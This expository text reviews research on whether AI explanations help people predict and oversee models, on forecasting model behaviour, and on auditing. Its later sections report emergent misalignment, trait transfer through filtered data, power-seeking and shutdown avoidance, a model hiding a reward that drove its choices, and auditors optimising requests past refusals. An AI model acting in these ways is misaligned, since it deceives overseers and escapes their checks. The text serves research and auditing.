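Guessing the apartment model's output tests simulatability, which is how well a person who has an explanation of a model can predict what it will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

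*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example of the second version. A language model's answer is that dolphins swim, and its explanation is that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect the model to give the same answer for starfish. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

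To score an explanation, researchers compare predictions made without it and with it. Suppose a reader sees one refused loan application and predicts the system's decisions on 50 slightly different ones. Without an explanation, the reader gets 30 right, or 60 per cent. With the explanation, the reader gets 36 right, or 72 per cent, a gain of 12 percentage points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

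$$\frac{0.72 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.30$$

The explanation has removed 30 per cent of the reader's errors. If it had misled the reader into getting only 27 predictions right, the score would have been −0.15. The score gives no credit for information that readers could already guess.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with 28 volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a score of about 0.05 on the scale above. With so few people, that gain could be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

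The volunteers' written comments suggest that explanations help when they state a criterion that also applies to the follow-up question. Volunteers did badly when a plausible detail in the explanation had no bearing on that question. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred from this how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

Language models gain more from explanations than people do. In Hong and Roth's wider set of tests, two models acting as readers improved by about 30 and 15 percentage points on average. Mayne and colleagues used five models as readers and found that explanations from all 18 models they examined helped, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37, but that 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four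 women, and its explanation gave a preference for not intervening as the reason, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

These results may not carry over to other tasks or to human readers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from two Qwen models' explanations, and suggests that its result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks were different. A model is also a poor substitute for a human reader. In Hong and Roth's study, the model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

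### Decisions with a chatbot's explanation

The numbers in the apartment model explained it faithfully because they were the whole model. The reasons a chatbot gives may not reflect how it produced its answer, so experiments that use these reasons test how a justification affects people, whether or not it reveals how the system works.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with prepared answers from a fictional language model. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

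*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people judged whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70 per cent of the time, either alone or with an explanation. Explanations did not significantly change how often people were right, however persuasive the wording was. Neutral explanations made people follow the prediction more often, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase with explanations came from cases where the prediction was wrong.

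In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could not easily check a model's answers. High-school graduates judged the model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Half of the model's answers were wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
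|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Answer and a summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Answer and the model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues found that showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two. It also led to as many correct judgments as showing them arguments for and against an answer. These results support a weaker conclusion than the paper's, which is that written reasoning persuades people without informing them and that only the two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people making eight judgments each, so the margin of error for each accuracy figure is about seven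 points, and the ranking is uncertain.

Planting errors in an explanation tests more directly whether people scrutinise it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation with a description, a model's moral verdict, and step-by-step reasoning. Sixty-nine per cent of readers reported an error when the reasoning contradicted itself, 66 per cent when it included invented details, and only 39 per cent when it left out an important step. When the reasoning was sound, 15.5 per cent reported an error. Readers noticed fewer errors when the tone was confident. Their trust in the system closely followed whether they agreed with its verdict.

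The difficulty of noticing omissions is a problem for oversight. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose even numbers without mentioning the reward for them, a reader who did not know about the reward would have had no sign that anything was missing.

### Where explanations improved decisions

The results are better in some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanations answered 72.5 per cent correctly, compared with 48.5 per cent for people who saw only its answers. The model alone scored 60 per cent, so the explanations helped people to correct some of its mistakes. One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, whereas people can't establish whether a particular student passed a course just by reading carefully.

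Experts can also check an explanation against what they know. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

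Spitzer and colleagues think that the reasoning helped doctors to recognise errors, but the evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it did not, so doctors who saw the reasoning had better advice. The reasoning still showed a benefit after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it had no significant effect in cases where the advice was equally right or equally wrong in every format. Doctors who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time, much the same as doctors who saw the diagnosis alone.

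A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, had a worse effect. When the first diagnosis was wrong, doctors adopted it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. More information about the model's reasoning did not make them more critical of its output.

Evidence from outside the model may be more useful than the model's own explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), non-experts could inspect the evidence behind an AI system's judgments of factual claims. They relied on the evidence in every version of the experiment, but used it less when they also had a written explanation, unless the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. An explanation can therefore discourage people from checking the evidence that would expose a mistake.

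All these experiments were short. Participants in the apartment study were laypeople who received a few dollars and worked with one kind of model. Park and colleagues' participants each saw a single item, and Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists diagnosed published cases rather than current patients. A loan officer who uses the same system for a year may learn where it goes wrong or may stop reading its explanations, and short experiments cannot show which is more common. Some of the studies also used artificial error rates. People who see a wrong answer half the time have more reason to stay alert than people whose system rarely fails.

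### What people say they want

Researchers have also surveyed whether people value explanations enough to give up some accuracy for them. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants valued interpretability in many applications and at every level of accuracy described to them, whether the AI advised a human or decided by itself. They considered it more important when the stakes were high and when the system distributed something scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy.

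Citizens' juries give people time to hear arguments and change their minds, whereas survey participants usually answer within minutes and without discussion. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two British juries of 18 people that each met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability, in four scenarios, including two in healthcare and one in criminal justice.

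In the healthcare scenarios, the jurors preferred accuracy to explainability. In the others, they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy. Jurors who favoured accuracy pointed to the effects of decisions on individuals and society and to more efficient services. Those who favoured explainability said it allows people to learn from a decision and improve their prospects.

That last reason may explain why the setting matters. A patient mostly needs the right diagnosis and can seldom change the result by behaving differently, whereas a job applicant who learns that they were rejected for lacking a qualification can acquire it. High stakes alone do not determine the preference, since a criminal-justice decision can be as serious as a medical one.

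The answers also depend on the choice that researchers offer. If Rudin is right that readable models often predict as well as opaque ones, people may not have to give up any accuracy in some of these settings, but the surveys do not test this. A preference for explanations also does not show that people would use them well or could tell a faithful one from a merely plausible one. Even people who have just used an explanation are poor judges of its value. In the radiology experiment, doctors found the different formats about equally helpful, although the doctors' accuracy varied with the format. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study rated the model's written reasoning among the least helpful for understanding how it reached its answer, yet those who read it in full judged at least as many answers correctly as any other group.

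### Seeing, knowing and contesting a decision

Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, argue that people who call for transparency often assume that anyone who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Two of these are that seeing a system is not the same as knowing how it works, and that the system may change while people observe it (as summarised in Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025, *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*). For example, if a company publishes a model's weights and then updates the model every month, outsiders have an accurate view of a version that people no longer use.

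The apartment experiments support the first point. People who saw all eight numbers had complete access to the model but were the worst at predicting it. The experiments also suggest a further difficulty, because people who saw the two-feature model understood it better but made no better decisions.

The strongest reply is that explanations also help people contest decisions. Suppose a credit system is right about 95 per cent of applicants. A woman it rejects cannot tell from this figure whether it was wrong about her. If the bank tells her it rejected her for missing a payment in March, and she has the receipt for that payment, she can ask for a correction. European law gives her a right to an explanation partly for this purpose. A more accurate system would make fewer such mistakes, but she would still need to know why the bank rejected her to challenge the decision.

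Murray-Rust and colleagues include this connection to action in their definition of meaningful transparency: transparency that is technically possible, relates to people's lives, and gives them a way to change something. They complain that most work on explaining AI is too technical for laypeople, ignores the organisation around the model, and gives people no means of redress. By their standard, a faithful explanation of a parking fine is worth little if no official has the authority to cancel the fine.

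A person needs less from an explanation to contest a decision than to predict the system. The woman needs to know only the true reason the bank refused her, not how it would treat anyone else. The experiments described here therefore do not refute this use of explanations, but they do not confirm it either, because none measured whether an explanation helped someone get a wrong decision reversed.

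Individual appeals also miss some faults. The woman can dispute a false entry in her own file, but the explanation she receives does not show whether the bank refuses people from her district more often than equally qualified people elsewhere. *Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. To find this kind of fault, that audience must include someone who can compare many decisions and knows what to look for, as the researchers did when they picked an apartment with three bathrooms.

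## Experiments on predicting what models will do

The participants in these experiments tried to predict a system's behavior from its explanations, but developers more often predict from measurements. They record the results from smaller models, earlier questions or test samples, and assume that the pattern will continue. This takes little or no understanding of how a model works, and it works best for predicting a language model's error in predicting text.

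### Scaling laws

Developers measure this error as the loss, the average log perplexity of the model's predictions for the next token. A loss of 2 bits means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of one in four. A scaling law relates the loss $L$ to the number of weights, $p$, and the number of tokens in the training data, $d$. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, here with simpler letters:

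$$L(p,d) = E + \frac{A}{p^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{d^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. Researchers train small models, estimate the five constants from the results, then use them to calculate the loss of a model they have not yet built.

In this invented example, each model has eight times as many weights and tokens as the one before:

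| Weights | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 200 million | 3.5 bits |
| 80 million | 1.6 billion | 2.5 bits |
| 640 million | 12.8 billion | 2.0 bits |

The loss fell by 1 bit and then by 0.5. This fits exponents of one third, because with those exponents an eightfold increase halves both shrinking terms. The next two drops should be 0.25 and 0.125, so a model with 41 billion weights should reach 1.625 bits. Training it would take about 4,000 times as much computing as the largest model in the table.

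Small errors grow in such a calculation. If a badly chosen training setting had raised the third loss to 2.05 bits, the drops would have been 1 and 0.45, and the predicted loss would have been 1.76 bits. The error of 0.05 bits in the third loss would have led to an error of 0.13 bits in the prediction.

Lourie and colleagues found that such settings matter more than anything else in the procedure. They used models with 4 to 34 million weights to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. When they tried only four or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not estimate a reliable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Few researchers had tried enough combinations to see the law in small models.

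### From loss to abilities

Users care about what a model can do, which its loss measures only indirectly. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes differ. A developer can therefore forecast the next model's loss fairly well, but may not know what a model with that loss can do until one has been trained.

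Part of the difficulty is that the loss averages over all tokens. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If the probability a model assigns to these tokens rises from one in eight to nearly one, the model has learned arithmetic, but its loss has fallen by only 0.0003 bits per token.

Steady progress can also look sudden when a task has many steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right with probability $q$ completes the task with probability $q^{20}$. As $q$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the success rate goes from 1 per cent to 12, 36 and 82 per cent. Scoring the steps separately would show the gradual improvement. However, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that some sudden jumps remain even when researchers change the measure.

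A re-examination of 46 tasks from an earlier study found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39 per cent). On the others, performance got worse as the loss fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, performance rose and then fell in one research group's data but improved steadily in another's, which differed in the number of answer choices and other details. The researchers concede that better techniques may overcome these difficulties.

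*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a forecasting technique that does not assume every task follows the same kind of curve. It uses a neural network to predict a model's accuracy from the model's past results and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network did 44 per cent better on average than a standard S-shaped curve. The network is itself hard to interpret, so this gain in predictability brings no transparency.

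### Success on individual questions

A model's average score on a test doesn't show which questions it will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, tried to predict this from what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, most of which run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand). Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. They also measured how hard each answer is to guess.

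GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with five people's ratings of a sample. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and estimated each model's ability on every scale. A model with an ability of 4 on a scale should succeed on half of the questions at level 4.

One small reasoning model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on scales for three kinds of reasoning. A typical question from a school mathematics benchmark required levels of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model solved 90.5 per cent of that benchmark. It solved 13.3 per cent of a set of olympiad problems that required levels around 4 and 5. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so a user who knew only the first score would have greatly overestimated the second.

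For each model, Zhou and colleagues also trained a predictor that combines many decision trees and uses only the demand ratings. They compared it with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a simpler method based on the words in the question. The table gives the chance that a predictor assigns a higher score to a random success than to a random failure, where guessing gives 0.5:

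| Predictor | Questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Words in the question | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

All three predictors did well within the range they had learned from. The predictor based on demand ratings did best outside that range, where the one based on words did no better than guessing. The probabilities from the demand ratings were off by about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks and about 4 points for new benchmarks.

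The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) shows that the decline was steepest for models that reason before they answer. The figure fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The researchers think this is because the 20 benchmarks do not cover every combination of demands and contain too few questions that are hard for the best models. Today's models are much stronger than any of the 15 in the study, so testing them would require even harder questions.

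This approach predicts individual cases without inspecting the model. It is also more useful to outsiders than many explanations, because outsiders can read the demand ratings and see why a question is likely to be too hard for the model.

### Hard tasks and failed attempts

A predictor can recognise hard questions well but be unable to tell which attempt at a question will fail. This matters most for agents, which may work on a task for hours. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10 per cent risk of failure, and every attempt at the second a 90 per cent risk, scores 0.90 on the measure in the table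 above. Within each task it scores only 0.50, because it gives all ten attempts the same risk.

The same thing happened in large collections of agent runs. A predictor given only how hard each task was for each agent scored up to 0.945 overall and 0.50 within tasks. Monitors applied to the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks, and probes of the agents' internal activity were also weak at that stage. The signal became stronger later, when stopping the run would save less.

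Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate that stopping runs early becomes worthwhile only when a predictor's score reaches roughly 0.84 to 0.93. A company can therefore use current predictors to decide which tasks to give an agent, but not yet to tell early whether a particular run is going wrong. White-box access made little difference to these early predictions, perhaps because much of what determines the result has not happened yet.

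### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size will contain none. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but it counts a near-failure as an ordinary success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, gets more information from the same tests by measuring how close each query came to producing the unwanted output.

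Because a language model picks its words partly at random, every query has some probability of producing a given output, even if the model nearly always refuses. Developers can calculate this probability from the model's own probabilities for each token, without waiting for the output to appear. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The mathematics of extreme values suggests that, for large $n$,

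$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

The researchers estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest test queries and extend the curve to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-100-million chance ($10^{-8}$) of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance ($10^{-4}$). The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000. A developer who had seen 1,000 refusals would learn that, among 100,000 queries, the riskiest would probably have a one-in-ten chance of succeeding.

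To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts, then checked the forecasts against the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models, each before and after safety training. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), compared with about 250 (2.4 powers of ten) for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries.

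Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The new method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, and the simpler method did so in 72 per cent.

Those figures are for the probability of one exact text. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked whether they contained a key ingredient or step, which is closer to what a developer would want to know. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

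They also forecast whether a model given particular standing instructions would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points on questions where none of the tested instructions had made the bad choice more likely than not, which are the cases where developers most need a forecast.

All these deployments were simulations, at most 1,000 times larger than the test, because generating billions of queries would have cost too much. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source. Real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt to refusals, so the errors after a release could be considerably larger.

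### Emergent misalignment

Forecasts of this kind assume that the model stays the same. Developers often train a finished model further on a narrow subject, and this can change its behaviour far outside that subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment.

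*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in the original experiment, 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The misalignment therefore depended on what the examples implied about why someone would write the code, not on the code alone.

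Other training data can have a larger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Such rates are hard to compare because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, they change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. The rates may also include answers that are bad only because the model has become less capable.

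One explanation is that the model infers from the training examples what kind of person wrote them. If the author seems skilled but ill-intentioned, the model shifts towards writing as such a person would on every subject. Another is that the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests these explanations on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The experimenters found a set of directions in the model's activations that represented a kind of character and existed before the narrow training. When they removed these directions from the activations throughout training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. Removing the same directions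 from the weight changes had almost no effect, which counts against the explanation that misalignment is an accident of those changes. But the experiment covered only one model, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the cause as contested.

Researchers first found this surprising behavior by reading the model's answers, and then explained it by inspecting the model's internals. The relevant directions were in the model beforehand, but nobody had a reason to connect them with insecure code.

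The best evidence that the effects of training can be predicted in advance comes from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before the narrow training and used them to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. However, fitting such a predictor requires scores from a model that has already become misaligned, so it can help predict where a known problem will appear but would not have revealed that the problem existed. Now that emergent misalignment is known, developers could check the relevant directions in a model's activations whenever they train it on new data.

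### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training data look harmless, whereas a careful reader might find the data that lead to emergent misalignment suspicious. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes how researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and have it write something unrelated, such as lists of random numbers. They then train a "student", a copy of the model from before it acquired the trait, on these lists, and the student becomes fond of owls too.

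Filtering the data does not reliably prevent this, because the lists contain only numbers, with no mention of owls for a filter to remove or an auditor to find. Researchers can find traces of the trait inside the student by comparing the model's activations before and after training. This is an advantage of white-box access over reading the data, though it works only after training.

Traits can pass between models through even less information than a list of numbers. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had a judge model score a student model's answers and trained the student to earn higher scores. The judge's trait passed to the student through the scores alone. The trait did not detectably pass when the judge had acquired it from other data or was built on a different model. Using an unrelated model as the judge may therefore reduce the risk.

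Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves computation by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the added part was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context, since students trained with the standing instruction "You are a helpful assistant" did not show the trait when that instruction was missing.

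*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the transfer of any single trait varies widely, but related traits consistently transfer together across the models it studied. That would give developers some idea of what to test for. Researchers also haven't settled on the mechanism. An early theory held that the model's output layer ties certain numbers to certain words, such as "owl", but later work found that the effect does not require this. For now, researchers can demonstrate subliminal learning and sometimes stop it, but they can't reliably predict when it will occur.

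### Consistency on easy questions

Even a finished model with a high score may not give the right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

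Their strictest measure is the probability that a model is right on all of 16 attempts, four at each of the four questions in a family. A single mistake can lower this score sharply. A model that tries each question six times and makes one mistake is right 23 times out of 24, or 96 per cent of the time. But the chance that four attempts picked at random from the six at the missed question are all correct is only one in three, so the model's score for the family is 33 per cent.

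The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts but averaged 85.8 per cent on the strict measure, which requires every attempt to be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind it on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure.

Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. For GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly all of it came from questions the model got wrong every time. It had a 97.9 per cent chance of being right at least once in four attempts at a question and a 97.5 per cent chance of being right all four times, so asking it again would hardly ever have exposed an error. The much weaker GPT-6 Luna scored 85.4 and 60.9 per cent on the same measures, so a user could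 often have noticed that its answers disagreed.

Different models also tended to fail the same version within a family of questions. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed one version, but the other three caused few failures. A company that uses a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects.

People's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide to these failures, because the types of question they found easier tended to be harder for the models. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which was among the models' weakest areas. Longer reasoning helped the models far more with symbols and text than with pictures. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the strict score from 55 to 97.5 per cent in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67 to 70 per cent in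 vision.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so these rates exaggerate how often models fail at everyday requests. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the questions weren't chosen to make those 16 fail.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Most of the variation between attempts is deliberate. A language model calculates a score $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

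$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature, $T$, controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. If two tokens have probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the first token approaches 100 per cent. A different token early in an answer can change all the text after it.

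A model's output can still vary at a temperature of zero because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In a large model, the order can depend on how many other users' requests the server is processing at the same time. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal scores.

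Engineers can remove both sources of variation by recording the random numbers or setting the temperature to zero, and by fixing the order of the calculations. An auditor with the same model version and the exact input could then reproduce a disputed answer, and would know that any difference came from a change in the model or the input.

Removing the randomness from a model's answers does not make them more accurate. If a model gives a wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent of the time, always choosing the likelier answer makes it wrong every time. The error becomes easier to reproduce, but a user who asks twice no longer sees differing answers that might warn of a problem. Removing the randomness also does not help with the questions that models in Kelly and colleagues' test got wrong on every attempt, or with slight rewordings that turn a right answer into a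 wrong one.

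## Records of real audits

An audit has to establish whether a system meets a standard, which takes more than reproducing a disputed answer to show what the system did once. Real audits have often failed to establish this, for reasons that have little to do with the model.

### From standard to publication

Auditors who apply different standards to the same data can reach opposite verdicts. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall a dispute over COMPAS, a program used in US criminal justice to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants because its false-positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Both can be true at once, as this invented example with 100 people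 in each group shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk, and reoffended | 42 of 60 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Rated low-risk, and reoffended | 8 of 40 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Did not reoffend, but had a high-risk rating | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

A high-risk rating is equally likely to be right in both groups, but people in group A who stay out of trouble are about four times as likely to get one as those in group B. Inspecting the program more closely would not settle which comparison matters, so somebody has to decide that before the audit begins.

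The auditor and the company then agree on the scope. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit can accurately describe the system it examined and still give a misleading picture of the company. For example, a developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use an internal version with fewer restrictions. A result can also become outdated without any change to the model's weights if the developer gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter.

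Access determines which tests the auditor can run. The auditor then compares the results with the standard, and the company gets a chance to correct factual errors. If there is a fault, the company has to fix it and someone has to check the fix. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a summary and send the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

### What each kind of access allows

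Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out the kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Run test questions and try to provoke bad outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Use the probabilities to improve those attempts |
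| White-box | Weights and activations, and the freedom to train the model further | Calculate effective attacks, study mechanisms, search for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Check the data and methods, and aim tests at known weaknesses |

Suppose a chatbot refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests from an auditor. With black-box access, the auditor can report only that these requests failed. With access to the weights, the auditor can calculate how small changes to a request would affect the answer, and have a program use those calculations to improve the request step by step until the chatbot complies. The auditor can also train the chatbot a little further. If it then gives dangerous instructions, it still had the knowledge when it was refusing. Documents might show that the developer's own testers had already found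 a way past the refusals, and interviews might show that a manager released the chatbot anyway.

Casper and colleagues found that, as far as the public knew in January 2024, voluntary outside audits of leading systems had mainly used black-box access. To address developers' worries about leaks, they suggest what they call de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any computation on a model but can't copy its weights. They also suggest having auditors work in secure rooms or sign contracts with penalties.

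The paper criticises Google for telling EU legislators in 2021 that other methods, such as auditing inputs and outputs, would always verify a system's performance better than access to its source code. Google's objection is reasonable for code, since a neural network's code reveals little about how it treats people, but it doesn't justify refusing access to weights, training data or staff.

In the later blind exercises with planted flaws, the most successful tools did not use the model's weights, which complicates the case for white-box access. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers typically have only black-box access.

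### A bias audit in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection describes these requirements on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Enforcement began in July 2023.

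The auditor must be independent, and has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, race and ethnicity category. This is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool screens 200 men and advances 80, and screens 150 women and advances 51. The women's impact ratio is

$$\frac{51/150}{80/200} = \frac{0.34}{0.40} = 0.85$$

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though only as a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met the audit requirement, although it may have broken other laws against discrimination.

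Now suppose that 50 more people applied without stating their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could lie anywhere in this range, depending on how many advanced:

$$\frac{51}{150+50} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{51+50}{150+50}$$

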